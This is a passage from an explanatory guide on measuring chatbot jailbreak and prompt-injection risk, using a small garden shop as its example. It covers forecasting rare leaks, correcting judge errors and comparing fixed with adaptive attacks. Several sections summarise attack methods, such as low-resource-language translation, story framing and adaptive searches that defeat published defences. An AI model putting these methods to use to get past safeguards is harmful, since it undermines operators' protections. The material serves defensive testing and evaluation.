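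The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. The log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. For a safety test, that difference matters more than the average error.

A smaller experiment used repeated sampling instead of a fixed sentence, which is closer to what the garden shop could do. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when too few prompts had succeeded, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a particular keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Using the highest rate seen in the test, with no extrapolation, was off by a factor of about three. When a prompt in the larger set worked more than half the time but none in the test did, the forecast gave the right warning 75% of the time.

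These results are better partly because the experiment was easier. It included only substances for which no prompt in a first trial had a p above 50%, and its forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts.

### What can make the forecast wrong

Ten points is a small sample, and the highest ones have a large effect on the forecast. In the worked example, if the threshold for the top 0.1% were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for the top 0.001% would rise from 13% to 29%. If the threshold were 0.5%, the forecast would fall to about 4%.

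Repeated sampling adds another error, because the highest rates in a test are partly luck. If all 1,000 prompts had a p of 1% and the shop tried each of them 100 times, the ten highest would each show four or five leaks, or perhaps six. The line would then wrongly predict that more dangerous prompts exist. To avoid this, the shop can use one set of attempts to find the prompts with the highest rates and a fresh set to measure them.

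The fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. A keyword can also be too broad, since it may appear in a refusal. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and they assumed attackers who don't learn from the model's answers. An attacker who keeps improving a message can end up with prompts outside the range that the line describes.

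An independent study found forecast errors even when the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open-weight models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

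They divide the error into several parts. One is noise from using so few points, which usually makes the forecast too high. The standard fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average a one-in-1,780 event. The tenth highest is much closer to its assumed position, so the fitted line rises too quickly. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

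Another part of the error comes from the shape of the distribution. If the real scores curve upwards from the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in both directions when they tried other scores on WildChat. The forecast was too high for ratings from an automatic toxicity classifier, probably because the highest ratings were close to a ceiling and the line continued past it.

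The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a working message that an attacker has pasted from a forum. A sample of 1,000 prompts will miss that message 90% of the time, while 100,000 later attempts will include it about ten times. When the sample misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary attacks, so a better formula for the line fitted to those scores wouldn't help predict the failures it causes.

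If the test prompts and the real ones come from different sources, checking that they are similar overall can't guarantee a good forecast either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by two common measures of overall difference and still be arbitrarily far apart among the rarest prompts.

Their solution is to retrain the model so that the forecast works better. In one experiment, a small model had instructions never to reveal a password, much like the garden shop's chatbot. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. A developer can do this, but the shop can't retrain a model it rents.

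### Searching for rare inputs directly

A tester with access to the model's internals could also look for the rare prompts directly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token, when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models with one, two or four layers.

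Importance sampling also works here in principle, with prompts instead of answers. But for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no prompt that produces them, and the estimate is then zero. Parulekar and Liu instead divide the rare event into stages. If one case in ten passes each stage, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event, and the tester never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten. Their method uses the model's internal activations instead of real text, so it depends on how well a fitted statistical model describes those activations.

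No method was best for every purpose. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than the strongest earlier one on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable for a safety check, but it could lead a developer to spend money on failures that hardly ever happen. A random input producing a particular token is also very different from an attacker getting a chatbot to reveal its instructions.

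### What a tester with only paid access can do

The garden shop can send messages to its chatbot and read the answers, but it can't see inside the model.

| Step | What it needs | Possible with messages and answers alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each prompt and count failures | Many calls | Yes |
| Test several rewordings of each prompt | A model or person to write them | Yes |
| Importance sampling with a weakened model | The target's weights | No |
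| Weighted ensemble, best version | Internal representations | No |
| Forecast from the probability of a fixed answer | Token probabilities for a chosen text | No |
| Forecast from repeated sampling | Many calls and at least ten prompts that sometimes work | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts and 100 attempts at each, the last step would cost $800 in target calls. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to rank among the highest. The shop could try every prompt 20 times, choose the 50 with the most leaks and give those 100 fresh attempts each. This takes 25,000 calls and costs $200. It may drop some weaker prompts, but a prompt with a p of 20% has a 99% chance of leaking at least once in its first 20 attempts.

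The prompts should resemble what real attackers send. Jones and colleagues recommend drawing them from past usage or a small beta test, so the shop could start with suspicious messages from its own logs. It can also check the method on its own data by fitting the line to a random 100 of its prompts and forecasting the highest rate among the other 900. If the forecast is far too low, it shouldn't use the line to forecast the highest rate among 100,000 prompts.

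A well-defended chatbot may leak too rarely for the shop to fit the line. A prompt with no leaks has an estimated p of zero, which has no score, so the shop needs at least ten prompts that have leaked. If it has fewer, it should try new wordings before paying for more attempts.

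## Errors made by the judge that scores the responses

A judge can flag an answer that leaked nothing (a false positive) or pass one that contains a leak (a false negative). The garden shop's program that searches for a code word produces a false negative when the chatbot paraphrases its instructions. A judge that looks for refusal phrases produces a false positive when the chatbot replies with nonsense, because the reply contains no refusal.

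Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

### Why most flags are false when leaks are rare

Suppose the chatbot leaks in 0.1% of attempts. The judge catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. In 100,000 attempts, the shop should expect these results:

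| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

When one answer in 1,000 is a leak and the judge is wrong about 1% of answers, the observed leak rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. About nine in ten flags are false, because harmless answers so outnumber leaks that even a low false-positive rate produces far more false flags than real ones. The leaks the judge misses barely affect the total.

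If the chatbot leaked in 10% of attempts, the same judge would report 9.9%, and only one flag in eleven would be false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

(1 - specificity)/(2 - sensitivity - specificity)

For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above 9.1%.

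With this judge, a chatbot that never leaked would still have a measured leak rate of 1.0%. Even if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would need about 100,000 attempts to tell that chatbot apart from one that leaks 0.1% of the time.

False negatives matter most when a run has no flags. After 299 attempts without a flag, the 95% upper bound on the rate of flags is 1%, but the bound on the rate of leaks is 1.1% if the judge catches 90% of leaks and 2% if it catches half.

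### Correcting the observed rate

Flags come from real leaks that the judge catches and from harmless answers that it gets wrong:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 - specificity) × (1 - true)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity - 1)/(sensitivity + specificity - 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 - 1), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

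Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 answers to score and 200 more with human labels. The 95% intervals that were not corrected for the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is with a very poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. Even with a good judge, the formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which flags are correct.

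### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

The shop has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and those estimates have errors of their own. For a run of m attempts, with H labelled harmless answers and L labelled leaks, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(observed × (1 - observed)/m + (1 - true)² × specificity × (1 - specificity)/H + true² × sensitivity × (1 - sensitivity)/L)/(sensitivity + specificity - 1)

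Suppose the judge flags 109 of 10,000 attempts. In a separate check it wrongly flags 2 of 200 harmless answers and catches 45 of 50 leaks. The corrected rate is 0.1%. If those error rates were exact, the 95% interval would run from 0 to about 0.35%. Lee and colleagues' method, which includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, gives 0 to 1.4%.

Running 100,000 attempts instead would leave the upper end at 1.4%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless answers. Two false flags in 200 are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. If the real rate is about 1.1%, false positives could account for every flag in the run. The formula can also give a negative leak rate, which Lee and colleagues replace with zero.

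Extra labels should therefore go mostly to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled answers of each kind and using the results to divide the rest. Their approximate rule gives 29 harmless answers for each leak in this example, and the exact optimum is over 300.

They also ask whether it would be better to skip the judge and have people label a random sample of the run. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Human labelling has the advantage when the leak rate is very low, but 200 labelled answers without a leak still give an upper bound of 1.5% on that rate.

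Resampling can replace the standard-error formula. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right. The researchers drew a new random sample of papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then applying the correction. They took the interval from the spread of the results. Their method assumes that the judge was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs. That assumption is risky in adversarial testing, where different attacks produce very different answers.

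### How repeats multiply false positives

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the mean attack success rate over all attempts is about one percentage point too high, regardless of how many times each test is repeated. But the share of tests with at least one flag grows with the number of attempts. For a chatbot that never leaks, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 attempts at a test is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%, so its ASR@100 would be 63% despite it having no weakness.

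At five attempts, 4.9% of harmless tests already get a flag. According to garak's *Reporting*, a run with five generations per prompt always includes this kind of figure, called hit@5. At 1,000 attempts, nearly every harmless test has a flag. The curve rises with the number of attempts just as it does for a chatbot with real weaknesses, so a forecast based on it may only predict more of the judge's mistakes.

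The 63% figure is correct only if false flags are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the chatbot words its refusals on one test in a way that the judge always wrongly flags, and the judge never flags its refusals on the other 99 tests. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but only 1% of the tests get a flag. Most judges probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

If each harmless test gets 100 independent attempts, the judge's false-positive rate per answer can be no higher than about 0.05% to keep false flags to 5% of tests. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 5,800 harmless answers without a false flag. Reading the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N jailbreaking, takes much less work. With 100 harmless tests and 100 attempts each, someone would have to read about 100 answers.

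### The same attacks under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak tests shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With 50 requests per model, each attack had 150 chances to succeed. The first judge counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which used StrongREJECT's written criteria to check whether an answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

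The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the answers back into English. The keyword judge counted it as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier in 94 (62.7%) and the model judge in 4 (2.7%). Its success rate was the highest of the eight attacks under the keyword judge and the lowest under the model judge.

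The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers gave no help but contained no refusal phrase. garak's MitigationBypass detector also looks for refusal phrases. Its list comes from ChatGPT refusals in an old dataset, so it may miss newer ways of refusing.

A keyword judge's error rate on one kind of attack may not hold for another. On Llama 2, the keyword judge flagged none of the 50 requests in their original wording, so checking those answers would have found no false positives. With the translation attack, it flagged 46 of 50, while the model judge flagged one.

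No judge was always the strictest. For DeepInception, which uses a science-fiction story, the model judge counted 56 of 150 cases as successes and the classifier counted none.

The success rate for 100 repeats of the unchanged requests on Llama 2 was 80% with the classifier, 100% with the keyword judge and 50% with the model judge. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of only 0.7% per answer could produce the model judge's 50%. But a manual review confirmed most of the requests the model judge had flagged, giving a success rate of about 42%, so false positives alone are unlikely to explain the result. The review did, however, rely on one author's own idea of success.

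When both attacks on Vicuna were limited to five answers, DeepInception's score rose from 32% to 66%, while the score for rewriting fell from 64% to 16%. A change of judge doesn't explain this reversal, because the same model judge scored both attacks before and after the change.

The model judge's 2.7% is also unverified, because nobody checked the judge's accuracy in this experiment. The records also don't fully show which answers each judge received when an attack produced several. The same Qwen3 model wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack, which then scored 50 out of 50 on Vicuna. The study covers three small models, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. Still, the 31 translated requests are direct evidence that the keyword score was far too high.

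### Different verdicts on the same answer

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer if it draws its words at random, as the target does. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues measured this effect with four attacks on five open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. They first counted an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, then only if all ten verdicts were harmful.

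The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge ran at temperature 0, the rate did not fall, and one verdict gave the same rate as ten in every combination.

The decline therefore came from randomness in the judge. The ten verdicts apparently concerned the same saved answer, because if the target had written a new answer for each verdict, variation among the answers should have caused some decline even with the judge at temperature 0. The result measures how consistent the judge is, not how reliably an attack works when repeated.

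Monteuuis and colleagues describe the effect of the judge's temperature in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they write that raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. In their results, however, the 54-point change is a drop in the share of prompts with ten harmful verdicts out of ten. For Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, that share fell from 86% at temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1, which doesn't show whether the success rate from a single verdict increased.

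Even a fairly consistent judge can cause such a large fall. If it gave a harmful verdict 91% of the time on each answer counted in the 86%, all ten verdicts would be harmful for only 39% of those answers, and the success rate would drop to about 33%.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat the ten-verdict rate as a correction of an inflated score, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because requiring ten positive verdicts also discards real successes. A judge that recognises a leak 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote over the ten verdicts would keep almost all such leaks and still remove most chance false positives. Neither rule removes a mistake that the judge makes every time, which can happen at temperature 0.

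The evaluation set was also very small. Monteuuis and colleagues mention 10 prompts in their discussion of random seeds but 1,000 in their appendix. The results fit the smaller number, because ten prompts with five seeds make 50 runs, and 86% and 32% are exactly 43 and 16 out of 50. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same under the stricter rule, but ten prompts are too few to show how large the drop would be on other requests.

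### How accurate garak's detectors are

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the detectors in garak 0.13.2, 82% of which follow fixed rules such as keyword matching. They ran 25 categories of attack on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5 mini, and collected about 23,000 answers. They then had Grok 4.1 judge the same answers with a general set of instructions.

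The two judges, garak's detectors and Grok, disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of those. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, so GPT-5.2 served as a verifier for the 22 categories. garak's detectors matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok 89% of the time.

| Attack category | garak's detectors | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
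| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoded requests | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Tree of attacks (TAP) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The 2% for misleading claims is too low to be explained by random mistakes. The detector and the verifier probably used opposite or unrelated definitions of success. Erez and colleagues suggest that the test may be ambiguous where both judges score poorly, as with controversial topics.

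garak's detectors did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of them wasn't the best choice. Replacing the few with the most to gain raised overall accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. The best result, 89.9%, came after 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy.

These accuracies depend on the verifier, which is also a language model. The paper's first author labelled 200 answers by hand, and the verifier agreed on 93% of them, with ten false positives and four false negatives. Since the four false negatives were harmful answers, at most 196 were harmless, and the verifier's false-positive rate in this sample was at least 5%. The verifier may be accurate enough to compare detectors that disagree on half their verdicts, but not to measure a leak rate of 0.1%.

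Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when leaks are rare. If a chatbot leaks in 0.1% of its responses, a judge that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

garak's published metrics avoid that problem but have another. garak ranks its detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

An F1 score above 0.8 counts as "excellent", and one of 0.2 or less as "critical". F1 depends partly on precision, which falls as successful attacks become rarer in the data. The judge from the first example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, has an F1 of 0.94 (excellent) on a test set in which half the answers are leaks, but only 0.15 (critical) on a chatbot that leaks 0.1% of the time.

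The metrics file also gives the sensitivity (`hit_recall`) and specificity (`pass_recall`) used in the correction formula. Not every detector has been evaluated this way, and some of the labels used to compute the scores come from language models instead of people. garak gives a confidence interval for F1 only when a detector has at least 50 labelled samples. The figures in the documentation only illustrate the file's format, so a tester has to look up the real ones in the installed version.

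### How many answers to check by hand

The shop should have people read flagged answers to count false alarms and unflagged answers to count the leaks the judge missed. If they read only the flagged answers, their corrections can only lower the reported rate, because they won't find the missed leaks.

A reasonable plan is to read every flagged answer if there are about 100 or fewer, or a random 100 if there are more. A sample of 100 gives the share of flagged answers that are real leaks to within about ten percentage points. The shop should also read at least 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers. If none of them contains a leak, the judge has probably missed leaks in less than 1% of the answers it passed. Reading 400 answers at 30 seconds each takes a little over three hours.

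Suppose the judge flags 80 of 2,000 answers. People read all 80 and find 40 real leaks. They also read 300 of the 1,920 unflagged answers and find three more. Each of those 300 stands for 6.4 unflagged answers, so the judge probably missed about 19 leaks. The estimated total is 59 leaks, or 3.0% of answers, while the judge flagged 4.0%. Because the estimate of missed leaks is based on only three found, the total could be anywhere from 44 to 96, or 2.2% to 4.8%.

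Weighting also matters for the judge's sensitivity, lowering the estimate from 93% to 68%. The judge caught 40 of the 43 leaks in the labelled answers, but the readers saw every flagged answer and less than a sixth of the others. The 3 missed leaks therefore represent about 19 among all the unflagged answers, so the judge caught 40 of an estimated 59.

Reading 300 unflagged answers isn't enough when leaks are very rare. In the run with 109 flags in 10,000 attempts, readers might confirm nine leaks. Even if they found none in 300 unflagged answers, the judge could still have missed as many as about 100. Lowering that limit to about ten would require reading 3,000 unflagged answers and finding none.

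Testing the judge on leaks the shop already has is usually easier. The shop can take them from old transcripts, or make them by removing the secrecy rule from a copy of the chatbot and asking for the instructions in many ways. If the judge flags all 59 of 59 such leaks, its sensitivity is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The collection should include translations, paraphrases and partial leaks, because a judge that catches 59 word-for-word copies may still miss a leak written as a poem.

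The readers should work from a written definition of a leak and shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. Nguyen and colleagues recommend covering every attack, language and style of answer in the run, and recording how the readers settled disagreements. They also recommend using a separate judge for the final score when the first judge has guided an adaptive attack, since the attack may have been optimized to produce answers that the first judge wrongly flags.

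The shop needs to repeat the check if it changes the judge's model or instructions. It also needs to do so when it adds a new kind of attack or replaces the model behind the chatbot, because either can change the kind of answer the judge has to score. For ASR@N, readers should confirm at least one flagged answer for every test that counts as broken. If the first flag turns out to be false, they should check the other flagged answers before counting the test as unbroken.

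## What a fixed test suite leaves out

A confidence interval applies only to the population the tests came from. If the garden shop picks 40 prompts at random from a tool's pool of 1,000 (the sampling frame), the interval estimates how often the chatbot would fail across all 1,000. Real attackers don't choose their messages from that pool, so a larger run makes the estimate for the pool more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the failure rate against real attackers.

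### Two precise answers for one model

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. One suite put each request into six kinds of fixed template, such as encodings and role-play, and the other used an attacker model to search adaptively. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. The intervals below use Wilson's method.

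| Suite | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 | 0.17% | 0.14 to 0.21% |
| Adaptive search | 667 of 7,826 | 8.52% | 7.9 to 9.2% |
| Both pooled | 747 of 54,782 | 1.36% | 1.3 to 1.5% |

The first two intervals are narrow and far apart, and the rates differ by a factor of 50. Similarities between the six versions of a request can't explain this, because even if all six always got the same verdict, the upper end of the templates' interval would rise only to about 0.3%. Counting requests instead of attempts would still leave a gap, because 80 successes can cover at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of them. Some of the gap may exist because the adaptive search could try several prompts per request.

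The pooled rate also has a narrow interval, but it describes an attacker who uses a fixed template six times out of seven, a proportion set by the test plan. If one attacker in ten used the adaptive search and the rest used templates, the rate would be about 1.0%, and if half used the search, it would be about 4.3%. More attempts with either suite wouldn't show which mix is right.

A suite's harmful requests can be as unrepresentative as its attacks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. It found far too many openly incriminating expressions, such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled bad actors rarely write. A chatbot that refuses mainly because of such words would look safer in the suite than it is.

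### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity the tester can't observe directly, much as a drug trial's survival rate estimates survival among future patients. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would be a mistake, even if both trials were very large. They argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have the same flaw.

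To define what a rate estimates, the tester needs a threat model and a counting rule. The threat model specifies what counts as a success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what access and resources attackers have. The counting rule could be one attempt per goal or ASR@N.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying quantities be comparable for the claim at hand. If the shop wants to know which version of its chatbot is safer, it should change only the chatbot and keep the goals, the attacker's resources and the counting rule the same. Measurement validity requires that the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

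Their main example is the comparison described earlier, in which Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts per request and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had one. This fails the first condition. They suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 prompts that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced during its search and count a success if any of them worked.

They also measured how often an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. They took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at temperature 2.0, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison doesn't fully meet the second condition. Still, a new attack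 that gets several tries should at least succeed more often than the plain request sent the same number of times.

The same 160 requests show how a comparison can lack validity. The original study reported success rates from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna with one try and no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study reported a success rate above 80% for GPT-4 in this category, but answering a permitted request is not a failure.

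Using the same judge for both systems isn't enough to make their attack success rates comparable either. In another example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the judge's error rates. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

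### How adaptive attackers do against tested defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used. The adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%.

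The next table gives some of the AgentDojo results for two models. In each pair of columns, "fixed" is a standard attack template and "adaptive" is an automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
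| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template failed against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of 80 scenarios. If the template ran on the same 80, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3.7%. That bound may be correct for the template, but it doesn't apply to adaptive attacks.

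These results took considerable effort. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants beat every challenge. Some of the attackers also had help that the garden shop's customers wouldn't get, such as a filter's confidence score after each try. Knowing how the MELON defence works raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%, but even 76% is far too high for a defence that anyone would rely on.

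Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and they warn against using the results to rank defences. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer studies still find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on the small model Qwen3-4B had an average success rate of 21.7% across defences, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

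An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a fixed one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded against most defences that had stopped a fixed attack, but they scored lower than the fixed attack in a few cases, especially against weak defences. A low adaptive score may therefore only mean the search was poor, so the tester should run the fixed attacks as well.

The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of two defenses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to resist attacks. The method that did better on fixed tests let 57.4% of adaptive attacks succeed, compared with 37.0% for the other.

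Some newer defences use the software around the model to restrict what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the evidence for these defences still comes from attacks older than the defences themselves. Some developers have begun running their own adaptive tests, but nobody has yet tested these defences independently with a common set of adaptive attacks. They may be much stronger than earlier defences, but low success rates for old attacks can't establish that.

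### What fixed suites do well

At the $0.008 per target call assumed earlier, 40 fixed prompts cost the garden shop 32 cents. Forty adaptive tests with 800 queries each would cost $256, plus the attacker and judge calls. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the shop could set the limit at 200 and pay at most $64 for target calls. Running these tests after each of 50 edits a month would still cost up to $3,200 a month.

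A fixed suite also repeats the same messages, which makes it good at catching old weaknesses that return. If last month's French-translation attack works again after an edit, the shop knows which message to investigate. An adaptive attack might find a different weakness each time, so the shop couldn't easily tell whether the edit had caused it.

But fixed test suites become outdated. CSET found that ready-made tools of this kind are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they have a built-in threat model and need a developer to add new attacks. Many have no active developer. A chatbot's score on such a suite can improve over the years while new attacks work as well as ever.

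Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare over time because the attacker can change as well as the model. Franco tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a stronger attacker model that had since become available. Messages that relied on persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole increase, partly because the two models did equally well against the adaptive search once unanswered attempts were excluded. The report's own figures for that search, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, don't support the claim that they did equally well. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would show how much of the increase came from the attacker, but Franco hasn't done so. Franco also abandoned another adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 after the credits ran out, which further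 limited the comparison.

Results from human attackers are even harder to compare. In one challenge from the competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. This difference is not good evidence that the filter helped the attackers, because participants differed in skill and chose how often to submit. The share of successful submissions therefore depends heavily on who took part.

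*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing with both fixed attacks that the developer kept out of training and new adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks show whether a defence works across a stated range of attacks. The adaptive attacks show whether the defence has removed a weakness or only blocked the known ways of exploiting it.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

When every system eventually fails, the effort an attack takes can still separate strong systems from weak ones, even though the success rate no longer does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two systems released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, for each system. This took an expert 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

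This gives a defender information that the label "broken" leaves out. Few people would spend a day of expert work to learn the garden shop's discount rule, but many might spend ten minutes. The exact ratio is less reliable, because another expert might have needed two hours or twenty. The two figures also measure different kinds of work, since the expert used a publicly known weakness in the first test but had to develop a new attack in the second. If someone published that attack, the next person could use it in minutes.

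Queries to first success are easier to count than hours, but their median can mislead if it leaves out the unbroken cases. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which excludes the 53% of scenarios that the attacker did not break. With those included, the median is above 800. Larsen's median of two queries also leaves out unbroken cases. It is safer to report the share of tests that the attacker broke within, say, 10, 100 and 800 queries, because this shows both how quickly attacks succeed and how many never do.

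Promptfoo recommends publishing the success rate, the median and 95th-percentile number of attempts, the cost per success, and the number of attempts allowed. If more than 5% of the tests remain unbroken at that limit, the tester knows only that the 95th percentile lies above it.

Effort is also hard to compare between people and software. On the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the participants together broke all 29 and the automated search broke 69% within 800 queries, but there were hundreds of participants and only one run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A query that takes a person several minutes to write may take software a few seconds, so ranking attackers by number of queries can give a different order than ranking them by hours or cost.

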